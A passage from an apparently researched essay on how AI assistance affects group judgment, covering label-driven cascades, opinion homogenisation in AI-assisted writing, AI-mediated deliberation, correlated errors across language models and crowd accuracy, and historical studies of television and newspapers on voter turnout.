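The last column weights the other two by how often the label was right. Overall the label helped, but groups would have done better by copying it, which would have made them right 75% of the time. When the label was wrong, groups did considerably worse than they would have without it. The evidence for this harm comes from only ten stories, with 40 groups in each condition, and group verdicts varied a lot from story to story.

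Lu and colleagues used participants' choices to estimate how much weight they gave each piece of information. On average, participants gave their own impression about twice as much weight as the label. The label counted as much as three or four earlier verdicts if they saw it after forming an impression, and about six if they saw it before. About a fifth of participants gave the label at least as much weight as their own impression.

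A model by Lu and colleagues shows why this minority matters. Suppose the first user thinks a story is fake, but it is labeled real. If the user trusts the label more than their own impression, they will answer "real". The second user sees that answer but learns nothing from it, since the first user would have said "real" whatever their own impression. The second user is then in the same position, and so is everyone after. This starts at a point Lu and colleagues call the Gateway. Past it, nobody's own impression enters the public record, so a thousand users agreeing is no more evidence than the label alone.

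If users' own impressions are right 70% of the time and they treat the label as slightly weaker evidence than that, the group ends up correct 89% of the time when the label is right and 62% when it is wrong. If they treat the label as stronger evidence, everyone follows it, and the figures are 100% and 0%. Following the label completely gives better results overall only if the label is right more than about 85% of the time, and this threshold is higher if spreading a falsehood is worse than missing a truth.

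In this model, the speed of agreement is weak evidence of whether a label is right. Below the Gateway, a wrong label slows agreement because users' own impressions conflict with it, but at 70% accuracy the average delay is only about half a user. Past the Gateway, agreement is immediate whether the label is right or wrong. A platform that called in experts only when agreement was slow would therefore miss errors when users trusted the label too much.

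In the simulations, giving users separate AI verdicts was a more reliable remedy. With a mixed crowd and AI that was right 85% of the time, it raised the share of correct outcomes from 85% to 99%. But the simulation assumed that different AI systems make independent mistakes, which is optimistic for products trained on much of the same text. People may also respond differently from simulated users. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a writing experiment that compares no AI, one general assistant and a pair of specialised ones, and notes that extra assistants can distract people as well as broaden their ideas.

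### Opinions that sound alike

It is less clear whether AI also makes opinions more alike outside such experiments. Most research has looked at writing, where similarity is easier to measure. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays with and without AI. Essays written with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were more alike in both wording and content. In a later experiment, individual ChatGPT users came up with more ideas, but different users' ideas overlapped more. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports that researchers have also found AI support can steer people towards viewpoints the model favours.

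The largest experiment on political opinions, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on issues such as immigration and healthcare. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a version based on each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their view. People edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

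About 10,000 other people then judged the writers from their paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. With AI help, writers seemed more alike on 22 of 29 characteristics. The standard deviation of how confident they seemed fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, because AI made hesitant writers sound much surer of themselves and confident ones only slightly more so. Although the writers seemed more alike, their opinions seemed 4.5 points more extreme.

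The writers' own opinions need not have changed, so this is mainly evidence about perceived agreement. Anyone who judges public opinion from AI-assisted posts, including researchers who estimate polarization from social media text, could think the public is more divided and more certain than it is. Röttger and colleagues found the effect difficult to remove. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't change how often they edited or preferred its text, and instructing the model to preserve their stance didn't reliably help either. Training that reduced the distortion also made people less willing to use the output.

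The distortions were smaller when people gave the model more of their own writing. Across 20 characteristics rated on a scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model received only a number for the person's level of agreement, and 4.8 points when it rewrote a whole paragraph the person had written.

### Agreement with help from a mediator

Other experiments have used AI to help people agree, with good results. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published their work on the Habermas Machine, a system that they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and designed to find common ground in small groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

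1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predicted rankings to choose a winner.
4. Members criticise the winning statement, the system revises it, and they vote again.

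*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that, in a study of 5,734 UK residents, views converged more in AI-mediated discussions than in discussions without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The AI's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight. This somewhat eases the worry that AI mediation simply favors the largest group.

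A pollster comparing opinions before and after would see the spread narrow, as in Southam. But here members wrote down their own views before the machine produced anything, and the statement drew on those views and on members' objections. Critics doubt that this is enough. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with real deliberation, because Habermas himself never held that discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández objects that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already favours one idea of what deliberation is for.

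Tessler and colleagues accept part of this, and point out that one could deliberately amplify minority voices by changing the voting rule. The rule therefore partly determines which agreement a group reaches, and someone has to choose that rule. Other systems aren't designed to produce a single statement. Pol.is, for example, groups people by how they vote on one another's comments, which shows where they disagree.

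A later study, described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, tested how people react to being told that AI will help run a deliberation, without showing them any AI output. Some groups were much less willing to accept AI involvement. If those groups stay away, any agreement reflects only the people who took part. Because taking part still takes time to read, write and return, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. These representatives could reach agreement without the people they represent changing their minds or hearing anyone else's reasons, so organisers would have to ask those people afterwards whether they agree.

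### Whether more or less agreement is the warning sign

Neither a rise nor a fall in agreement is a reliable warning by itself, because either can happen when people learn something true. Agreement rose as doctors came to accept that smoking causes cancer, and it falls when part of the public catches an official lying. A fall is worrying when people split into camps that reject each other's evidence, and a rise is worrying when people are drawing on fewer separate sources.

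Rising agreement is easier to miss than rising division. People already recognize that a divided country may be in trouble, but a poll showing that people have come together will look like good news, even if a single assistant brought them together. There is little evidence that AI is already doing this to whole populations. Groups in the cascade experiment followed a label about unfamiliar news stories, and the studies of writing measure style more than opinion.

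A population can also become more dependent on one source while its opinions don't change, as Northam's would if its residents switched to the assistant and it told them what they already believed. A pollster with room for one extra question should therefore ask people where they got their answer, and keep asking even in years when the answers stay the same.

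## How accurate a population's combined beliefs are

Researchers can score the accuracy of a population's combined belief, such as a town's average guess about the height of its river, when a record or a later event settles the question. Elections and markets depend on combined judgments, so an error in the combined judgment can do more damage than individuals' errors.

### Why an average beats most of the people in it

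In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses at the weight of an ox, from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, 9 more than the true weight of 1,198. At least half of the contestants were off by 36 pounds or more, so the middle guess was much closer than most of theirs. Some guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out.

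Part of this advantage is pure arithmetic. For any set of guesses,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance of the guesses.

The average squared error of individual guesses equals the squared error of the crowd's average guess plus the variance of the guesses. When the four residents guessed the height of the river on their own, their average squared error was 1,250. The variance was also 1,250, so the error of the crowd's average was 0. With the assistant, the residents' average squared error fell to 250 and the variance fell to 25, but the squared error of the crowd's average rose to 225. Because a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the crowd's average can't exceed the average squared error of its members.

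The equation doesn't show that a more varied crowd is more accurate, because changing the spread of the guesses usually changes the other two terms as well. Douven (2026) makes this point in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* and cites forecasting data in which wider spread went with a larger collective error. Douven also warns that stories like Galton's are chosen because they are striking. In large collections of professional forecasts, the crowd's advantage over a forecaster picked at random is often modest.

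Averaging people's estimates does not remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. In polls by KFF, an American health policy organisation, the average guess at foreign aid's share of the federal budget has been about a quarter or more, while the actual figure is about 1%. Polling more people would measure the average guess more precisely but would not bring it closer to the actual figure.

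### What correlated errors cost

Most shared errors are less obvious, because people overestimate together on one question and underestimate together on the next. Suppose n people estimate many quantities, each person's errors average zero across the questions and have variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r.

1. The error of the crowd's average is (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n)/n, where eᵢ is person i's error.
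2. Squaring this gives n² products, each multiplying one person's error by another's or by their own, all divided by n².
3. In n of the products a person's error is multiplied by itself, and each of these averages s². The other n(n − 1) products average rs².
4. The crowd's mean squared error is therefore (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²)/n², which simplifies to s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the result is s²/n, so a thousand people together have a thousandth of one person's squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, the crowd is only as accurate as a smaller number of independent people, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this effective number of judgments to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The effective number approaches 1/r as the crowd grows, so at a correlation of 0.1, a crowd of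 any size is no more accurate than ten independent people.

Now suppose 1,000 people start using AI. It halves each person's error variance, but it also makes their mistakes more alike.

| | Each person's error variance (s²) | Error correlation (r) | Crowd's mean squared error | Effective number of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| With AI | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

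Testing these people one at a time would show that AI had halved their error, even though the error of their average had doubled.

In a large crowd the mean squared error is close to s² × r, so halving s² helps only if r less than doubles. A small group can benefit even if r more than doubles, because most of its error is the kind that averaging over more people would remove. With the values in the table, AI makes the average more accurate for groups of up to five people, makes no difference for a group of six, and makes the average less accurate for larger groups. For example, a couple choosing a mortgage would benefit, but a jury of twelve would become less accurate, with its error rising from 0.175 to 0.225.

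The formula also shows why a poor judge can be worth consulting. If a forecaster has an error variance of 0.5, averaging in an equally good forecaster whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.8 lowers the variance only to 0.45. Averaging in one with twice the error variance but uncorrelated errors lowers it to 0.375. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about AI forecasters.

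### Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

The rise in correlation would be smaller if people used several AI systems that erred independently. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether AI systems' errors are independent, using 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The questions were settled between 2019 and 2025, and each had at least 20 human forecasters. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a single probability on each question. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

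The three models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. By the formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro's text gives 1.3. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but leaving out the 27% of questions where this looked likely raised the correlation slightly, to 0.78. All three also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

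Much of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors could come from the events being forecast rather than from the models thinking alike. Suppose three people forecast the chance of heads in a series of coin tosses by each picking random numbers between 0% and 100%. All three forecasts will be too low when the coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails, so their errors will correlate at 0.75 even though the three people have nothing in common. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found in human crowds, but a fair comparison would use human forecasters on the same 568 questions, which the study doesn't include. The figure of 1.2 is still the right measure of how little a user gains by averaging the three forecasts, but it is weak evidence that the models share misconceptions.

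Better evidence comes from questions whose answers don't depend on luck. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

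Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72% of the 1,000 items, compared with about 94% for independent models with the same individual accuracy. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority readings, though that can't explain the shared errors on the law questions.

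Improving AI models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, as do models from the same developer. In the table above, greater accuracy therefore corresponds to s² falling while r rises.

Too little disagreement can be a warning sign for someone who asks several assistants. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 such advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent on 61% of questions. If a panel disagrees much less often, either the questions are easy or the advisers make the same errors. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those,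 far more often than nine independent judges would be.

### Whether the human crowd has moved

Shared errors in models harm a population's beliefs only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for such adoption in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each one he took the last crowd forecast before that month and the first after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the models' forecasts (correlation 0.20). But the crowd and the models may both simply have been moving towards the correct answers, so Spiro also controlled for the direction of the eventual outcome.

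With that control, the pull of the models was 0.023 (p = 0.36), so chance could easily have produced it. A pull of 0.023 means that if the models were 10 points above the crowd, the crowd moved towards them by about a quarter of a point. The confidence interval runs from slightly negative to 0.073, so a strong pull is unlikely. The study could have missed a weak one, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting a pull of the size it measured. Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 such questions.

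Two features of the design make a real effect harder to detect. The study used GPT-4o and the other models in place of the ChatGPT of early 2023, which was weaker and may have given different answers. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually careful, and they were so much more accurate than the models that they had little reason to copy them. Their Brier score (the mean squared error of a probability forecast, where lower is better) was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model.

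Spiro also compared the crowd's bias with the models' across five subject areas. The two matched closely before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28). He takes the early match as a sign that the models learned their biases from people, in which case consulting a model would mostly confirm people's existing errors. That is plausible, but with so few subject areas, the change could be chance. Some of the match would also arise if, for example, technology had fallen short of everyone's expectations in those years.

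### Advisers as good as the experts

The gap between people and AI has since almost closed. Metaculus holds tournaments between professional forecasters and AI bots, many of which search the news before they answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far smaller than chance variation. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. After the spring tournament, which was also close, Metaculus warned that such a result doesn't prove a tie. On another benchmark, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The human forecasts on that benchmark date from 2024, so the comparison relies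 on extrapolation.

The tournaments also show that adding bots to a team improves its score only up to a point. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the added bots. If those bots' errors had been independent, more of the errors would have cancelled out.

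Suppose everyone in a large population starts consulting the same AI, which is more accurate than a typical member. Each person's own judgment has an error variance of 1, and errors have a correlation of 0.1 between people, so the squared error of the crowd's average judgment is 0.10. The AI's errors are unrelated to theirs and have variance v. If each person gives the AI a weight of w and their own judgment a weight of 1 − w, a person's expected squared error is (1 − w)² + w²v, and the crowd's is 0.1(1 − w)² + w²v. Each person's own error is lowest when w = 1/(1 + v).

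| AI's error variance (v) | Best weight for each person | Each person's error | Crowd's error at that weight | Crowd's error at the weight best for the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.125 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Each person gains from consulting the AI, whatever its accuracy, but the crowd's combined belief becomes more accurate only if the AI's error variance is below an eighth of a person's. An AI that is five times as accurate as the average person makes the combined belief worse. People sensibly give the AI most of the weight, so its error, which they all share, replaces individual errors that would have cancelled out. Spreading people over three models would help only a little. If the models' errors correlated at 0.77, it would cut the part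 of the crowd's error that comes from AI by about 15%.

Whether AI passes this test depends on the subject. The best bots now match teams of professionals, who are themselves a crowd, so an ordinary public would probably do better by deferring to them on the sort of question found on Metaculus. The benefit is much less clear for questions about a town's own affairs, where the AI has read little and residents know different things. Even when deference helps the crowd, the last column of the table shows that people would do better together if they gave the AI less weight than is best for each of them alone, which nobody has a personal reason to do.

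### Experiments in which help improved the crowd

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Those with a strong assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no forecasts, even when the researchers had instructed the strong assistant to be overconfident. The researchers had predicted that everyone would settle on similar numbers and that the group's combined forecast would suffer, but the data did not consistently support this. Six questions are too few to measure shared errors well, however many people answer, because those errors appear across questions.

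A cancer diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), found that AI help made people's remaining errors less alike. Without AI, participants were right 67.8% of the time and a majority vote was right 70.5% of the time. With AI help during the task, individuals reached 75.5% and the majority 82.6%. Among those who had also trained with AI, individuals reached 81.3% and the majority 88.8%. Errors probably became less alike because people had been missing the same difficult cases and the AI caught many of them, leaving more individual slips. Advice therefore makes people's errors less correlated when it corrects a mistake they already share, and more correlated when it introduces a new one, as the wrong labels did in the cascade experiment.

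People can also benefit from an AI's accuracy while still judging independently. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures on ten sets of decisions, including skin cancer diagnosis and spotting deepfakes. In the usual procedure, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The alternative was more accurate in all ten, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

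The advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while the independent tiebreaker agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, using a tiebreaker did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, so it helps overall only if the AI is right fairly often (77% of the time here). It also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a similar benefit in a study by Abels and Lenaerts. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the people were less accurate than the models but more varied.

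The most encouraging evidence on correcting a widely shared error concerns conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults, who each described a conspiracy theory they believed. In the second experiment, average belief fell by 14.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100 among people whose theory GPT-5.2 argued against, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked to it about an unrelated topic. Of those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

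The first experiment removed possible causes one at a time. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies. Instructing the AI to argue without facts cut the effect from 10.9 points to 3.8, so people were mostly responding to evidence. Costello and colleagues pooled the second experiment with two from 2024 and found that the effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, but still 10.7 points among those with low trust.

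Averaging can't remove a false belief that a large part of a population shares, so correcting it should make both individuals and the crowd more accurate. However, the new experiments measured belief only right after the conversation, and the researchers chose which side the AI argued. The experiments did not test whether people would move just as far towards a false claim backed by plausible but wrong evidence.

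### Scoring a whole public

All this evidence comes from volunteers and forecasting enthusiasts. For the general public, the most direct measure is a survey of factual questions that official records can answer, such as the unemployment rate or the share of residents born abroad. Pollsters have asked such questions for decades, but they usually publish only the average answer or the percentage who were right. Tracking error correlation requires each person's answers to every question.

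The calculation is then simple. In a large sample, the squared error of the average answer divided by the average person's squared error is approximately r. Suppose 1,000 residents estimate 40 percentages, and the average person's squared error is 400 (about 20 points off) while the crowd's is 120 (about 11 points off). Then r is 0.3 and the effective number is about 3.3. The following year might bring either of these results:

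| | Average person's squared error | Crowd's squared error | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 | 120 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Next year, if everyone gains | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Next year, if only individuals gain | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 1.3 |

The correlation r rises in both cases, but the crowd becomes less accurate in only one. A rise in r is therefore a reason to check the crowd's error, but isn't harmful in itself. The number of questions matters more than the number of people because each question supplies only one example of a shared error.

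Some errors on these questions are poor evidence of what people know. David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis argued in 2018 that people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones whatever the subject, so part of the error on foreign aid or immigration comes from how people use percentages. Partisans also give answers that flatter their side. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by more than half. Respondents to online surveys can now also ask a chatbot, which would raise their scores even if they knew no more than before.

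Using household inflation expectations avoids the problem of choosing which questions to ask. The University of Michigan has asked Americans every month since the late 1970s how much they expect prices to rise over the next year, and their answers can be checked against official statistics twelve months later. The median answer was too low in June 2021, at 4.2% against actual inflation of 9.1%, and too high in June 2022, at 5.3% against 3.0%. These errors were large, but Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei had found in 2007 that surveys, including Michigan's, predicted American inflation better than statistical models.

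The coin-toss problem applies here too, since no household could have foreseen the war in Ukraine. Professional economists also missed the surge. It is fairer to measure how much larger the households' error is than the professionals' in the same month, because this removes most of the bad luck they share. The spread of the answers is also worth recording. Many people give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a sudden cluster of answers at 3.2% would suggest that those respondents got the figure from the same source.

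Neither measure works for policy preferences, which have no official answer. The political scientist Scott Althaus, in work from the late 1990s onwards, estimated instead what a public would think if it were better informed. The method uses surveys that test people's political knowledge as well as asking their opinions:

1. Model how opinion varies with knowledge within each group, defined by characteristics such as income, race, sex and education.
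2. Predict each person's opinion as if they had the top knowledge score, leaving everything else about them unchanged.
3. Average the predictions and compare the result with the actual poll.

A hypothetical town polls its residents on a bypass. Half of them are shopkeepers, and half of the shopkeepers and half of the other residents are well informed. Among shopkeepers, 70% of the well informed and 30% of the rest are in favour. Among other residents, the figures are 50% and 40%. The poll shows 47.5% in favour, but if everyone thought as the well-informed members of their own group do, it would show 60%. The difference of 12.5 points is the information effect. Althaus found that such differences in American polls often amounted to several percentage points and didn't cancel out across the population.

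The estimate assumes that knowledge causes the difference in opinion. But people who follow politics closely may differ from other people in ways that surveys don't record, so giving everyone the same facts might not change the other people's minds. Deliberative polls offer a partial check. They survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefings and time for discussion, and then survey them again.

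If AI informs people well, the information effect should shrink over time, as less informed people come to hold the views of better-informed people like themselves. It would also shrink if everyone took their opinions from the same assistant. To tell these two explanations apart, a pollster would have to compare the new opinions with those that well-informed people held before they began using the assistant.

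## What television and newspapers changed

AI assistants are too new for anyone to have measured their effects on a public over twenty years. Researchers can measure the long-term effects of older media because television reached most American homes within about a decade, daily newspapers have opened and closed for well over a century, and officials counted the votes throughout. Most studies of these media measure which sources people use, what they know about politics, and turnout, the share of eligible people who vote. Turnout is a rough measure of participation, and the studies provide much less evidence about trust.

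### Comparing early and late places

Most of the studies use the same design. Suppose Eastford got television in 1948 and Westford in 1953. Between the elections of 1946 and 1950, turnout fell from 60% to 55% in Eastford and from 58% to 57% in Westford. Turnout fell by one point even without television, so the estimated effect of television is the other four points of Eastford's decline. Researchers can check this estimate against other elections. Before 1948, turnout should have changed by about the same amount in both towns, and the gap should stop widening once Westford has television too.

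The reason Westford had to wait matters. If stations opened first in towns where people were already losing interest in politics, the comparison would attribute to television a decline that had begun without it. The design works best when the opening dates depended on something unrelated to politics.

Two interruptions to the spread of television in the United States helped researchers measure its effects. The government banned new stations during the Second World War, and in September 1948 the regulator stopped issuing licences for more than three years because neighbouring stations were interfering with one another. The largest and richest cities still got television first, so Matthew Gentzkow's *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006) also used the reach of the signals, roughly 100 miles. Newton County, Indiana, had 27 people per square mile and got television when Chicago did. Gentzkow could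 compare counties like it with equally rural ones that were too far from a big city to receive a signal. He repeated the analysis in 18 groups of similar counties. Turnout fell with television in all of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 17.

The design measures only differences between places, so it would miss any effect television had on the whole country at once, such as a change in how presidents campaigned.

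### American television

In Gentzkow's main estimates, each year of television lowered turnout by about 0.2 percentage points in midterm elections, when Americans elect Congress but no president, and by 0.07 points in presidential elections, though the presidential figure could be due to chance. In his abstract, he attributes between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s to television. The half refers to midterms and the quarter to presidential years, and neither is precise. Outside the South, midterm turnout fell by 11 points between the 1950s and the last two decades of the century. In Gentzkow's preferred model, television accounts for 5.6 of those points, but estimates from his other models range from 4.1 to 9.5.

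The 1952 National Election Study shows how this could have happened. Interviewers questioned 1,899 people before and after that year's election, when the licence freeze had left much of the country without a television station. Gentzkow compared respondents in counties with and without television, allowing for differences such as income and education.

| | Whole sample | Difference in counties with television |
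|---|---|---|
| Read about the campaign in a newspaper | 79% | −11 points |
| Heard about it on the radio | 70% | −28 points |
| Could name the House candidate they had voted for | 49% | −34 points |
| Could name the Senate candidate they had voted for | 66% | −24 points |
| Could name the candidate for governor they had voted for | 76% | −11 points (could be chance) |

People who got television gave up sources that carried more political coverage. In the early 1950s, network radio scheduled about seven times as much news as network television. National television newscasts lasted 15 minutes, and local stations typically gave 20 of their 30 minutes of news to sport and weather. Television covered presidents reasonably well but hardly covered House candidates, because one station's signal could reach many congressional districts. People's knowledge of House races fell most, and turnout fell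 most in midterms.

This did not require anyone to believe anything false. A viewer could understand all of an accurate newscast and still not know who was running for Congress.

Evidence from a 1992 newspaper strike in Pittsburgh fits the same explanation. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak compared residents who had television but no local paper for eight months with similar people in a nearby county. The Pittsburgh residents knew less about the House campaign but just as much about the presidential race.

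Gentzkow tested whether thin local coverage explained television's effects by checking whether they were larger where a station's area contained more congressional districts. The effect on midterm turnout was larger there, but the 1952 survey showed no matching pattern in what people knew. The survey also covers only one point in time, and the estimates for knowledge have wide margins of error. Gentzkow concluded that the loss of information played an important role but couldn't say how much of the fall in turnout it explained.

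The evidence on trust is weaker still. Gentzkow cites research showing that people who rely mainly on television news trust the government less, but that may be because people who already distrust the government prefer television.

### Norway and Canada

When Norway's parliament debated a public television service, opponents warned of "American conditions". Broadcasts began in 1960, but the mountains made transmitters expensive, and the signal took more than two decades to reach everyone. Neighbouring communities could get it years apart because of the terrain between them and the transmitter.

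Sørensen (2016), in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, combined those dates with four decades of turnout records from each municipality. He also used a panel survey covering three successive national elections, so the results can't come from differences in who lived in the places that got the signal first. Television quickly became a major source of political information, interest in politics grew, and turnout rose modestly.

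BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017) adds that Norwegian television replaced radio as a political source but didn't reduce newspaper subscriptions. Turnout in local council elections rose by a similar amount, although television provided little coverage of local politics. Viewers who had become more interested in politics could still turn to local newspapers for that coverage.

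Evidence from Canada points against the view that public television is good for democracy and commercial television is bad. Until 1958, the government allowed only one station in each area, either public or private, so viewers could not choose between them. *From Couch to Poll* (Bühler and Dickens, 2024) studied turnout in 263 electoral districts from 1935 to 1958. It found that television lowered turnout by 2 to 3 points on average, and that the fall came entirely from districts with public stations. Districts with private stations showed no detectable change.

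Private and public stations showed about the same amount of entertainment, and newspaper circulation fell at similar rates in their cities. For every hour of nationally produced information in prime time, however, private stations showed about 40 minutes of local material and public stations about 18. The public broadcaster's task was to build a national identity, while private owners made local programmes because they were cheap and popular.

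Members of Parliament from districts with private television also mentioned places in their own district more often in speeches, and voted against their party more often, than those from districts with public television.

Bühler and Dickens simulated the spread of the television network 500 times, with transmitters opening in slightly different orders, to estimate how strong a signal each district could have expected. They then used only the difference between the actual and expected signals, which they treat as chance. This method accounts better for when television arrived than for who ran it. The public broadcaster kept Toronto and Montreal for itself, and private stations served many smaller places, so other differences between the districts with public stations and those with private ones could explain part of the result.

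| Television | What it carried | What people gave up for it | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, commercial | Mostly entertainment, little on local politics | Newspapers and radio | Fell |
| Norway, public | Serious news and educational programmes | Radio | Rose slightly |
| Canada, public | Mainly national news | Newspapers and radio | Fell |
| Canada, private | More local news | Newspapers and radio | No detectable change |

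Turnout fell where people gave up sources that covered the candidates on their own ballot and got little local coverage in return. Ownership doesn't explain the differences between the cases. The explanation based on lost coverage was formed after the results were known, and four cases are too few to establish it.

Norway is a fifth supporting case. It liberalised broadcasting in 1981, and cable then spread to different areas at different times. *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that where more homes had cable, turnout in municipal elections fell and people came across less political information in the mass media. Two kinds of television had opposite effects in the same country, although twenty years apart.

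### Newspapers opening and closing

If losing newspapers lowers turnout, gaining one should raise it. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2009), in *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, used annual directories to track every general-interest English-language daily in the United States from 1869 to 2004, then compared counties where a paper opened or closed with other counties in the same state and year.

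Up to 1928, an additional newspaper raised a county's turnout by about 0.3 percentage points on average. The first paper raised it by 1 point, and later papers added much less. Reading a newspaper made a person an estimated 4 points more likely to vote, which implies that about a quarter of eligible voters read the typical first paper.

Newspapers tended to open in growing towns, where turnout was gradually falling because newcomers vote less. Despite this trend, turnout rose when a newspaper opened, so it is unlikely that prosperity or political excitement caused both the opening and the higher turnout. Openings and closings of trade and financial papers, which face similar economic pressures but carry little political news, had no significant effect on turnout.

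Many early newspapers openly declared for a party, so the same records can be used to test whether newspapers persuaded voters. The arrival of a Republican paper had no measurable effect on the Republican vote, and Gentzkow and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than half a percentage point in presidential elections. These papers seem to have affected turnout much more than party choice. After radio and television arrived, newspapers' effect on turnout shrank in presidential elections but stayed about the same in congressional elections, as one would expect if the newer media replaced only newspapers' national coverage.

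In *Meet the Press*, Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio (2014) studied Italian cities between 1993 and 2010 and found that new newspapers raised turnout in municipal elections and made city governments more efficient. They also found that these benefits weren't limited to a city's first newspaper.

*The Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007, on a date set by contract thirty years earlier, so local politics that year can't have caused the closure. The larger *Cincinnati Enquirer* kept publishing. In *Do Newspapers Matter?*, Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido (2009) reported that in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied most on the *Post*, fewer candidates ran for municipal office the next year, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout fell. Their estimates are imprecise because they come from one closure and a few suburbs.

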